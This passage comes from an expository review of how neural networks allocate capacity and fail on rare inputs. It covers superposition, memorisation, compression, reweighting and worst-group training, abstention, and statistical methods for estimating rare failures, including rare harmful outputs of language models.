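Features inside a network also compete for capacity. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a feature that is present also produces a weak false signal for the features that overlap with it.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the share of a dimension that feature i receives as

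Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the vector that represents the feature and the sum includes every feature j. Suppose two features share one dimension, with vectors of length 2 and 1 pointing the same way. The first has a capacity of 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and the second has 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Across all features, the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

At the lowest loss, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than that, and a whole dimension if more capacity would still reduce it by more. In a simple network that Scherlis and colleagues solve exactly, features share dimensions only when they are rare enough. If every feature is present half the time, the most important ones get a dimension each and the rest get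 nothing. If every feature is present 1% of the time, a feature with only 3% of the importance needed for a whole dimension still gets part of one, because rare features seldom appear together and so seldom interfere.

That comparison makes all features equally rare, but the same equations also apply to features with different frequencies. Suppose two features have the same effect on the output when present, but one appears in 1% of inputs and the other in 0.01%. If both share dimensions, the rarer one gets about a hundredth of the other's capacity, yet the typical error when it is present is about the same. It needs less capacity because it seldom interferes with anything. Frequency cancels out here, much as it does with variable-length codes, so the network doesn't necessarily handle a feature crudely when it gives that feature little capacity.

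This calculation assumes the best possible weights, which training may not find. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studies how networks learn a mixture of common and rare tasks. In the paper's simplified model, features can't overlap, and a network with N dimensions does best by keeping the N features with the highest product of frequency and strength. Small networks learned something each time a rare task appeared, but updates from common tasks erased it before the task appeared again. Larger networks had enough dimensions for the common tasks, so those tasks soon stopped producing large updates, and the networks kept what they had learned about the rare task.

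Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added examples of two artificial tasks to ordinary training text, at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies. Models also learned a task less well when 100 examples arrived together every 100 batches than when one arrived in every batch, although the total was the same. A model short of capacity can therefore forget what it learned from one rare example before the next arrives, which a theory of the best final allocation leaves out.

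### Why rare cases have to be memorised

Although a single example could be noise, Feldman proved in 2020 that memorising it can be necessary when the data have a long tail, meaning many kinds of input that are each rare but together common. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) concludes from this that an example may be hard to learn because the model has to memorise it, not because it is useless.

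Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of input, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so that together they make up 10% of all inputs. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 368 of these kinds appear exactly once. If no rule links them to anything else, a model that treats single examples as noise will fail on all 368 kinds, which make up 3.7% of future inputs. A model that memorises the single examples can get those inputs right, but it will also memorise any wrong labels among them.

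Another 368 or so of the rare kinds don't appear in the training set at all, and memorising can't help with those. The two numbers are expected to match. Dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the size of the training set estimates the missing mass, which is the chance that the next input belongs to an unseen kind.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this estimate to explain why language models state false facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that has seen many birthdays learns what sentences about birthdays look like and gives plausible dates some probability, but if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, it cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

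A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be bad at predicting text, which it is trained to do. The result therefore assumes the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier version of the result in which the rate of false statements roughly equals the missing mass. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

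These errors differ from those in the biography experiments because a larger model can store a fact that was below a smaller model's threshold, but not one that never appeared in its training text. Adding the missing fact in later training may not be enough either. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training language models on new documents and found that they learned little about rarely mentioned places and soon lost what they had learned. The models also gained and then lost knowledge of frequently mentioned places.

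### What compression removes

If a shortage of capacity reduces performance on rare inputs first, removing capacity from a trained network should do the same. Engineers routinely remove capacity so that networks need less memory and computation. They do this by pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned image classifiers gradually during training. Removing half the weights of an ImageNet classifier lowered its overall accuracy from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. With 90% of the weights removed, overall accuracy was 72.6% and 637 classes differed significantly from the average change. Quantising the weights to eight bits affected 119 to 144 classes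 in this way, depending on the method.

Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training pictures, so class frequency can't explain much of the harm from pruning. Hooker and colleagues asked people to examine the pictures on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed. About 20% of these pictures had wrong or inadequate labels, compared with 9% of other pictures, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. Pruning harmed performance on unusual and ambiguous pictures, which only partly overlap with rare ones.

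Medical images give a clearer test of the effect of class frequency. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned networks trained on chest X-rays and on images of skin lesions. The most common X-ray class had 507 times as many training examples as the rarest. The researchers compared four pruning methods and removed up to 95% of the weights. With all four, rarer conditions lost accuracy earlier and lost more of it, though there were exceptions. They suggest that the network has more duplicate features for common diseases, so losing some does little harm, but they did not test this directly.

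The pruning method can also cause uneven damage. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. Most of the uneven damage in these networks came from pruning each layer separately, and changing the method could remove that part. The smaller remainder did seem to come from the loss of capacity.

#### Fewer bits for rare languages

Language models are usually trained on far more English than Bengali or Zulu, so translation offers another comparison between common and rare inputs. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, quantised five models and tested translation between English and 55 other languages. With two bits per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model lost about 2 points on a standard translation score for Japanese and French, but up to 17 for Bengali and Malayalam.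 They warn that scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, though a gap this large is hard to dismiss. With four bits per weight, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters rarely lost more than one point. One exception was translation from Zulu, where the 70-billion-parameter model lost 6 points with one quantisation method.

*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) found that, in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, three-bit quantisation harmed text prediction two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Thomas then added a small correction for each language, which increased the number of parameters by 0.12%. For languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, this recovered 70% to 83% of the loss in text prediction, but only 17% to 28% of the loss in accuracy on test questions.

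Engineers also use low precision during training, which can slow the learning of rare facts. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small language models on biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times. Models trained with four-bit arithmetic needed about 1.3 times as many exposures to learn a fact as those trained with 16-bit arithmetic, although their average loss was only 0.5% higher. When the biographies were mixed into web text, the four-bit models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures, and their loss was 2% higher.

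Lu and Zhang attribute much of the deficit to slower learning, caused by rounding errors that add noise to the gradient, rather than to a lack of storage. The average loss hides the deficit because common facts dominate the average. In their data, the most common ninth of the people accounted for half of the text about facts, and models of either precision learned the facts about those people well. This supports the fifth premise, that average scores conceal poor performance on rare inputs.

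### Larger models and search

The most obvious objection is that these shortages will disappear as models grow. The biography experiments that trained for long enough to test capacity used models with at most a billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. If the threshold frequency falls as Gu and colleagues measured or predicted, a model 100 times as large can store facts that are 200 to 370 times rarer. The link between size and factual knowledge is regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses it to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models. Such estimates can be very rough. Gu and colleagues' similar estimate for GPT-4 ranged from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

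Making a model larger lowers the frequency threshold but doesn't remove it. Many facts may still fall below it, since most people and places appear in very few documents. The results for small models still apply to the many users who run small or quantised models because they are cheaper.

Search is a more direct solution for facts, because a model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to store it. In the language model report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a smaller model that could search did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger one that couldn't. The developers still train their models to know many facts, because knowing a subject helps a model write good search queries and some questions require it to combine several facts.

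A model also has to detect when a search is needed. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A developer can make the model search before every factual answer, but that helps less when a rare case looks ordinary, as with the myocarditis patient, because nothing in the case prompts a search.

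## Ways to give rare inputs more capacity

If a network's pieces are already in the best places for the average loss, fitting rare inputs more closely means fitting common ones less closely. In the two-stretch example with 73 pieces, the best placement has 63 pieces in the common half and 10 in the rare half. If the trainer multiplies the loss on every rare input by 100, the common half counts about 100 times as much as the rare half, instead of 10,000 times. The fifth root of 100 is about 2.5, so the common half should now get 2.5 times as many pieces as the rare half, or 52 pieces to 21.

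| Weight on each rare input | Pieces in common and rare half | RMS error, common half | RMS error, rare half | Average squared error, relative to the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63 and 10 | 0.000046 | 0.0018 | 1 |
| 10 | 58 and 15 | 0.000054 | 0.00081 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 52 and 21 | 0.000068 | 0.00041 | 1.87 |
| 10,000 | 37 and 36 | 0.00013 | 0.00014 | 7.3 |

Giving rare inputs a weight of 100 in the loss makes their typical error 4.4 times smaller and the typical error on common inputs 1.5 times larger. This is worthwhile if the same squared error does 100 times as much harm on a rare input as on a common one, because the weighted loss then measures total harm.

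The last row gives the result of weighting each example by the inverse of the input density, 1/p(x). *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (Yu, Yang and Townsend, 2022) proves that, with these weights, very wide networks with one hidden layer learn roughly as they would from evenly spread examples. The weights should therefore also remove much of the extra time that rare regions take to learn, if those regions contain enough examples.

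A larger network could give rare inputs more capacity without taking any from common ones. Keeping 63 pieces in the common half and raising the rare half to 21 takes 84 pieces, or 15% more. But enlarging the network isn't enough, because the plain average loss is lowest when only one or two of the 11 extra pieces go to the rare half.

### Why importance weights can fade

The factor of 100 is an importance weight. Trainers can also show the network each rare example 100 times as often, or discard most of the common examples. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) call these methods upweighting, upsampling and subsetting, and note that upweighting and upsampling are equivalent on average. But these two differ from step to step. A batch of 1,000 examples from the two-stretch data usually contains no rare examples, so the importance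 weight has no effect, while upsampling puts about ten in every batch.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights can lose their effect as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights made no visible difference.

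With squared error, a network that fits every example exactly has zero loss for any importance weights, so there is no trade-off for the weights to change. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a very wide network in the kernel regime learns almost the same function with or without importance weights. The training examples fix the directions in which gradient descent can move the parameters, and only one point reachable along those directions fits all the examples. Gradient descent therefore ends at the same point whatever the importance weights are, although they change the path it takes.

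Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so it needs a different explanation. Suppose a classifier has one common example at 0 and one rare example at 1. Its score is a straight line with slope s, which crosses zero at the boundary b between the classes. If the rare example has weight w and the slope is steep, the loss is approximately

e^(−sb) + w · e^(−s(1−b)),

which is lowest at

b = ½ − ln(w) / (2s).

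With w = 100, the boundary is at 0.27 when the slope is 10, which gives the rare class most of the space between the examples. When the slope is 100, the boundary is at 0.48. Training keeps steepening the slope, because a steeper slope always lowers the loss on examples the classifier already gets right, so the boundary drifts back to the middle.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses this effect formally, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple explanation. Giving an example a weight of 100 is like including 100 copies of it, and copies don't move a boundary that lies halfway between the nearest examples of each class.

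Wang and colleagues address this with a loss that falls more slowly than cross-entropy as the classifier becomes more confident. For example, if the loss falls as 1 divided by the score, the best boundary is at 1/(1 + √w), which is 0.09 when w = 100, however steep the slope. In their experiments, reweighting with such a loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

Other remedies stop the network from fitting every example so confidently. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of weighting examples, as did batch normalisation, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Stopping early also keeps the effect. When they adapted the language model BERT to a new task, extreme weights still mattered for more than 100 passes through the data, and people usually stop after three or four. But the effect of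 a weight of 100 then depends on the penalty and the stopping time, so the trainer can't just set the weight to match the harm of an error.

Discarding common examples changed the predictions in their experiments, even where importance weights could not. But it can waste a lot of data. With ten million examples, a trainer would have to discard all but about 2,000 to balance the two halves of the two-stretch example.

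### Training for the worst group

Instead of choosing a weight in advance, a trainer can divide the examples into groups and minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max over g of L_g(θ).

Here θ is the network's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The usual algorithm gives each group a weight and multiplies it at every step by a factor that grows with the group's loss, so a group whose loss stays high counts for more and more. With the two halves as groups, the best placement splits the 73 pieces almost evenly, as in the last row of the table.

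Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this on large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men, and ordinary networks often get them wrong.

| Training settings | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
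| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |

With standard settings, both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures in every group correctly, so the first premise, that capacity is limited, was false. Group DRO had almost nothing left to improve on those pictures. The networks still did badly on blond men because what they had learned about them did not carry over to new pictures. The strong penalty prevented a perfect fit, so fitting one group better could mean fitting another worse. Ordinary training then classified only 40% of the worst group's training pictures correctly, while group DRO classified 93% correctly.

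Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, whereas deep feature reweighting needs labels only for a held-out set. It trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only the last layer on the held-out set, which has equal numbers of examples from each group. Hill and colleagues found that most of the benefit comes from this balance. When the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data, retraining did not improve on ordinary training.

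In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) train language models on mathematics problems, which they group automatically by how often the model has recently solved them in eight attempts. Groups with a high average loss get more weight, even if they contain few problems. Across models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by an average of 10.6% relative to the standard method. This approach relies on answers that a program can check. Because the groups reflect difficulty, a rare problem gets extra weight only if it is hard for the model.

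### Training for the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk needs no groups at all. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of inputs. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula that suits training:

CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[max(0, L − t)] }.

L is the loss on an input, E is the average over inputs, and t is a cut-off below which losses don't count. If 98 of 100 inputs have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have losses of 1 and 3, the average loss on the worst 2% is 2. Setting t to 1 gives the same result, 1 + 50 × 0.02 = 2.

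This objective never gives an input more than 1/α times its ordinary weight. With α at 1%, the rare half of the two-stretch example can get at most the 100-fold weight in the first table. The worst-fitted common inputs also get extra weight, and they make up nearly all of the worst 1%.

Optimizing for the worst fraction of inputs gains nothing when the score is plain accuracy. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a model that is wrong on 5% of inputs is wrong on half of its worst 10%. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the model with the fewest errors overall is therefore also the best on the worst fraction. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) extends this result to other objectives. The result doesn't apply to losses that measure how wrong an answer is, such as squared error.

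The 2021 paper avoids the problem by choosing at random among several models. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on every input. Any one model is always wrong on the same 10% of inputs, but a random choice among the five is wrong at most a fifth of the time on any input. The average accuracy is still 90%. A patient with a rare disease would have at least an 80% chance of the right diagnosis, whereas a single model might always get it wrong. However, two identical patients might get different diagnoses.

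### Adding neurons where the error is high

Loss weights change the training objective, but gradient descent may still leave the kinks in the wrong places. In *Adaptive Two-Layer ReLU Neural Network*, Liu, Cai and Chen (2021) address this with the solve, estimate, mark and refine loop used in mesh refinement. They train a small network, estimate its error on each linear piece, and mark the pieces with above-average error. They then add a neuron with its kink in the middle of each marked piece and train again.

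On a curve with one narrow peak, their network grew from 10 neurons to 13 and then 20, and ended with a relative error of 0.0038. An ordinary network had twice that error with 20 neurons and needed 38 to match it. Both 20-neuron networks had the same number of parameters, so the improvement came from better placement of the neurons. When the researchers instead started the new neurons at evenly spaced positions, the network grew to 30 neurons and still had a slightly larger error.

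The method worked less well with two inputs, because each new kink is a line across the whole input space. For a function that changes abruptly around a circle, 578 neurons produced many small pieces where the function is nearly flat. An ordinary network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons had a lower error with less than a third of the parameters.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Basis-Inspired Deep Neural Network for Solving Partial Differential Equations*, try to keep new neurons local by adding them in blocks modelled on the small, local functions that engineers use on a mesh. On differential equations with sharp local features, this design had much lower errors than a standard network with a similar number of parameters. Li and colleagues also describe methods that leave the network's structure unchanged and move the training points to places where the error seems high.

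Differential equations suit these methods because a computer can check a proposed solution without knowing the true one. If the equation is u'' = g, the trainer can calculate the second derivative of the network's output at any point and subtract g. The difference, called the residual, is zero everywhere for an exact solution. A large residual points to a place that needs more neurons or training points, and the trainer can create new points without collecting data.

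For most rare inputs, no equation or equivalent check can measure the model's error without the correct answer. For example, calculating how wrong a diagnosis is requires the correct diagnosis as well as the patient's records and the model's output. Mathematics problems and computer programs are exceptions when a program can check the answer. Liu, Cai and Chen's method needs more than correct answers for individual inputs, because it compares the network with a target that is known everywhere. In the two-stretch example, a training set of 1,000 examples probably has none in the rare half, so the measured error there would be zero and the loop would add no neurons.

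### Making more rare examples

If real examples are scarce, a trainer can generate artificial ones. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) do this for pictures without group labels. They sort each class into clusters of similar-looking pictures and adapt an image generator to produce pictures from any chosen cluster. They generate more pictures for smaller clusters, train a classifier on the real and generated pictures, and then retrain its last layer on a balanced set of generated ones.

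They tested the method on CelebA and on Waterbirds, in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The Waterbirds training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, including results that Luo and colleagues collected for earlier methods. DDB, a 2025 method by Parast, Azam and Akhtar, also generates pictures.

| Method | Uses group information | Waterbirds | CelebA |
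| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | No | 73.2% | 44.6% |
| Group DRO (2019) | Yes | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| DDB (2025) | Yes | 93.0% | 85.8% |
| SAGE (2026) | No | 89.5% | 85.7% |

On these two tests, the newest methods hardly improve on older ones that use group labels. Their progress is that they come close to those results without the labels. SAGE also reduced average accuracy on CelebA from 95.5% to 90.1%.

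Extra pictures help only if they show the rare cases. When Luo and colleagues prompted an unadapted generator with "a photo of" each class, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 73.2% to 70.5%. Targeted pictures raised it to 77.5% before the last layer was retrained. The generator can produce these pictures because it was trained on many birds and landscapes, and only the combination is rare.

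Rare diseases are harder because the clusters depend on visible similarity, so a patient with giant cell myocarditis could end up in the same cluster as patients with an ordinary heart attack. Someone who knows the difference could request the right examples, but the generator would also have to have learned what distinguishes the two conditions. On pictures of skin lesions, SAGE scored 57.8% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. That beat the other methods compared, but it is far too low for medical use.

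### Abstaining

A system can also decline to answer, or hand the case to a person, when an input looks unfamiliar. This doesn't change the network, but it requires a warning signal, a threshold and someone to take over. Even a good signal produces many false alarms when the inputs it looks for are rare. Suppose it flags 90% of the rare inputs in the two-stretch example and 1% of the common ones. Out of a million inputs, people would receive about 10,000 common ones and 90 rare ones, and the network would still answer the other 10 rare ones.

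The threshold can fail a rare group too. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of possible labels. When there are only two classes, returning both means the classifier is uncertain. The researchers set a threshold so that about 90% of the sets would contain the correct label. In one test, 89% of all sets contained it, but only 51% of the sets for waterbirds on land did. That group made up 2.5% of the pictures used to set the threshold, so its failures lowered the overall figure by only about one percentage point.

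Using a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, these thresholds raised average coverage of the worst group to between 86% and 88%, with little difference between training methods. Octadion and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding by Jones and colleagues that abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between groups. The cause is similar, because a single threshold is applied to groups whose confidence scores differ.

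Setting separate thresholds requires labelled examples from every group. Under the rule Octadion and colleagues use, a group needs at least 9 examples for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99% coverage. In the two-stretch example, a trainer would have to collect about a million ordinary examples to find 99 rare ones.

### Rare inputs that nobody has named

Group DRO, deep feature reweighting and separate thresholds help only with rare groups that someone has already named, because a person or a rule has to decide which examples belong to each group. Importance weights for a chosen group and images generated from text prompts have the same limitation.

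Conditional value at risk, SAGE's clusters and automatic feature reweighting don't need group labels. Automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer, giving more weight to examples whose correct label received a low probability from the first network. Hill and colleagues found that it works mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. But all three methods still need examples of the rare case in the data, and those that focus on high-loss examples can mistake a mislabeled example for a rare case. If the training data contain no examples of the rare case, abstaining may be the only method in this section that helps, and it works only if the system flags the input as unusual.

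Even a named group can be too broad. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the rare group in Waterbirds between training and testing. Most of the methods it compared became notably less accurate on that group. Similarly, a hospital could train a model carefully for a group named "inflammation of the heart" and still miss giant cell myocarditis if nearly all the training cases in that group were milder forms.

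## What tests can show about rare failures

The fifth premise is that average test scores hide poor behaviour on rare inputs. Suppose one in 100,000 queries to a chat model is about an uncommon drug interaction. If the model fails on 20% of those queries and on no others, its overall failure rate is two in a million.

A tester who draws 100,000 queries at random should expect 0.2 failures, and the chance of seeing none is

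(1 − 0.000002)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 82%.

If users send a billion queries a day, the model will fail on about 2,000 of them, even though it probably got a perfect score on the test.

### What a clean test rules out

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance that n random queries all pass is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches 3. A tester who sees no failures in n queries can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

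| Random queries tested without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day within that limit, at a billion queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.5 million | 2 in a million | 2,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Random testing needs about 100,000 times as many queries as testing the class directly, because the class makes up one query in 100,000. With 14 queries from the class, the tester has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure, whereas random testing needs about 1.5 million queries for a similar chance. If 300 queries from the class all passed, the class could cause at most about 100 failures a day, and establishing the same limit with random testing would take 30 million queries. But to test the class directly, the tester has to know that it exists and be able to collect examples of it.

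An average error also limits how common large errors can be. By Markov's inequality, if the average squared error is E, at most a share E/t² of inputs can have an error larger than t. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, find that such limits are far too loose to be good estimates. In the two-stretch example with the best placement of 73 pieces, the limit allows up to 0.24% of inputs to have errors above 0.001. The whole rare half is only 0.01% of inputs, so all of it could have errors that large, and about three quarters of it does.

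### Rare classes inside a test set

A test can include a rare class and still not reveal that a model does poorly on it. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 heart patients, 20 of whom have a subtype that nobody has labelled. The model classifies 95% of the other patients correctly but only 10 of these 20. Its overall accuracy is 94.1%, less than one point below its accuracy on the other patients.

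Labelling the subtype afterwards would reveal the gap but not measure it precisely. With 10 correct answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy on the subtype runs from about 27% to 73%. To narrow it, the hospital would need more patients with the subtype, and enlarging a random sample adds few of them.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability, so the same query can get different answers. A failure can therefore be rare because the query is rare, or because the model rarely gives the bad answer to an ordinary query. Statisticians call the rare end of a distribution its tail, so there is a tail of inputs and a tail of outputs.

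A model with an overall failure rate of two in a million might fail 20% of the time on one query in 100,000 and never on the rest, or it might fail two times in a million on every query. Repeating one ordinary query would reveal the second problem after about half a million answers, but would never reveal the first.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, checking each model's single most likely answer to every request and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but its random samples included at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate as Llama-3.1-8B on most likely answers, but a lower rate, 63.9%, on random samples.

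If the five premises of the uneven-capacity argument hold, errors should be larger on inputs that are rare in the training data, but the premises imply nothing about unlikely answers to common queries.

The two tails can still interact, because the chance of a bad answer depends on the query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. Rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about 0.02% to 45%. The researchers didn't measure how common each wording was in the training data, so these changes may be unrelated to rarity.

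### Extending a line through the highest scores

A tester can learn more from each query by measuring how close the model comes to failing, even if it doesn't fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such measurements to forecast the worst case among far more queries than they test:

1. Find the chance p that each test query produces the failure.
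2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n. The score there is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and this plot is a straight line for one of them, the Gumbel shape.

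Suppose a tester scores 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has a failure chance of at least 10⁻¹⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻¹². Going from 100 to 1,000 queries reduces the exponent by a quarter, from 16 to 12. A straight line means each further tenfold increase also reduces the exponent by a quarter, so the riskiest query's forecast failure chance is 10⁻⁹ among 10,000 queries, about 2 × 10⁻⁷ among 100,000 and about 9 × 10⁻⁶ among a million.

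A chance of 10⁻¹⁶ is too small to measure by waiting for the failure to happen. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose a specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the model's word probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

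In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated each query's chance of producing the failure from repeated answers to that query. 75% of their forecasts were correct about whether at least one query would produce the failure more than half the time.

These experiments don't test what happens when a new kind of query appears. For each substance, one model wrote all the queries from one instruction, and the researchers divided them between the test and the simulated deployment. Jones and colleagues also note that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

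#### The same idea for approximation error

Junike and Oesting apply extreme value theory to a network that prices stock options from five inputs. They start from the fact that if N test inputs and one new input come from the same distribution, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have the largest error. The new input's error therefore exceeds the largest test error with probability 1/(N + 1). After a test of 100,000 inputs, about 10,000 of the next billion should have larger errors than any in the test.

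To estimate how large those errors might be, they fitted a curve to the 270 largest errors in a test of 100,000 inputs. The curve includes a maximum error size because a network's error is bounded on a limited range of inputs. They estimated that 0.26% of prices would be wrong by more than a third of a cent, and the true share was 0.25%. The estimates were accurate for errors that occur at least once in 10,000 inputs, but unreliable for rarer ones.

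The inputs were spread evenly over their ranges, so no part of a range was thinly sampled. Junike and Oesting also made the test ranges narrower than the training ranges, because many machine learning methods do poorly near the edge of their data. The tests therefore left out the edges, where a network's output can be especially irregular.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling deliberately tests risky inputs more often, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. Suppose a tester draws half of 1,000 test queries from the class that makes up one query in 100,000. Each query from the class is now 50,000 times as common as in real use, so a failure on it gets a weight of 1/50,000. About 100 of the 500 queries from the class will fail, and the estimated failure rate is

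(100 × 1/50,000) / 1,000 = 2 in a million.

This is the correct rate, with a typical error of about 9%. Random testing would need about 60 million queries for the same precision.

The importance weights also make it possible to interpret the results of a search for failures. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in real use. Once weighted, such a failure adds almost nothing to the estimate.

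*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several estimators on three small transformers with one to four layers. The inputs were random sequences of tokens, and the rare event was that the model predicted a particular token next. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could use only 65,536 runs of the model, so random sampling would almost always have returned zero.

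The importance sampling method that adjusted the probability of each input token separately was more accurate on the smaller models, while the one that accounted for how tokens act together was more accurate on the larger models. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model produces rare harmful answers. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers sampled from the original model would contain no failure 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's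 weights and relies on another model to classify which answers are harmful.

Importance sampling can still miss a whole class of queries. If the tester's altered distribution almost never produces them, the estimate will usually be close to zero, just as with random testing.

### Estimating without a failing input

Activation extrapolation estimates how often an unusual combination of activations, the numbers a model's units compute, would produce a failure. It bases the estimate on the model's activations for ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need to find any failures.

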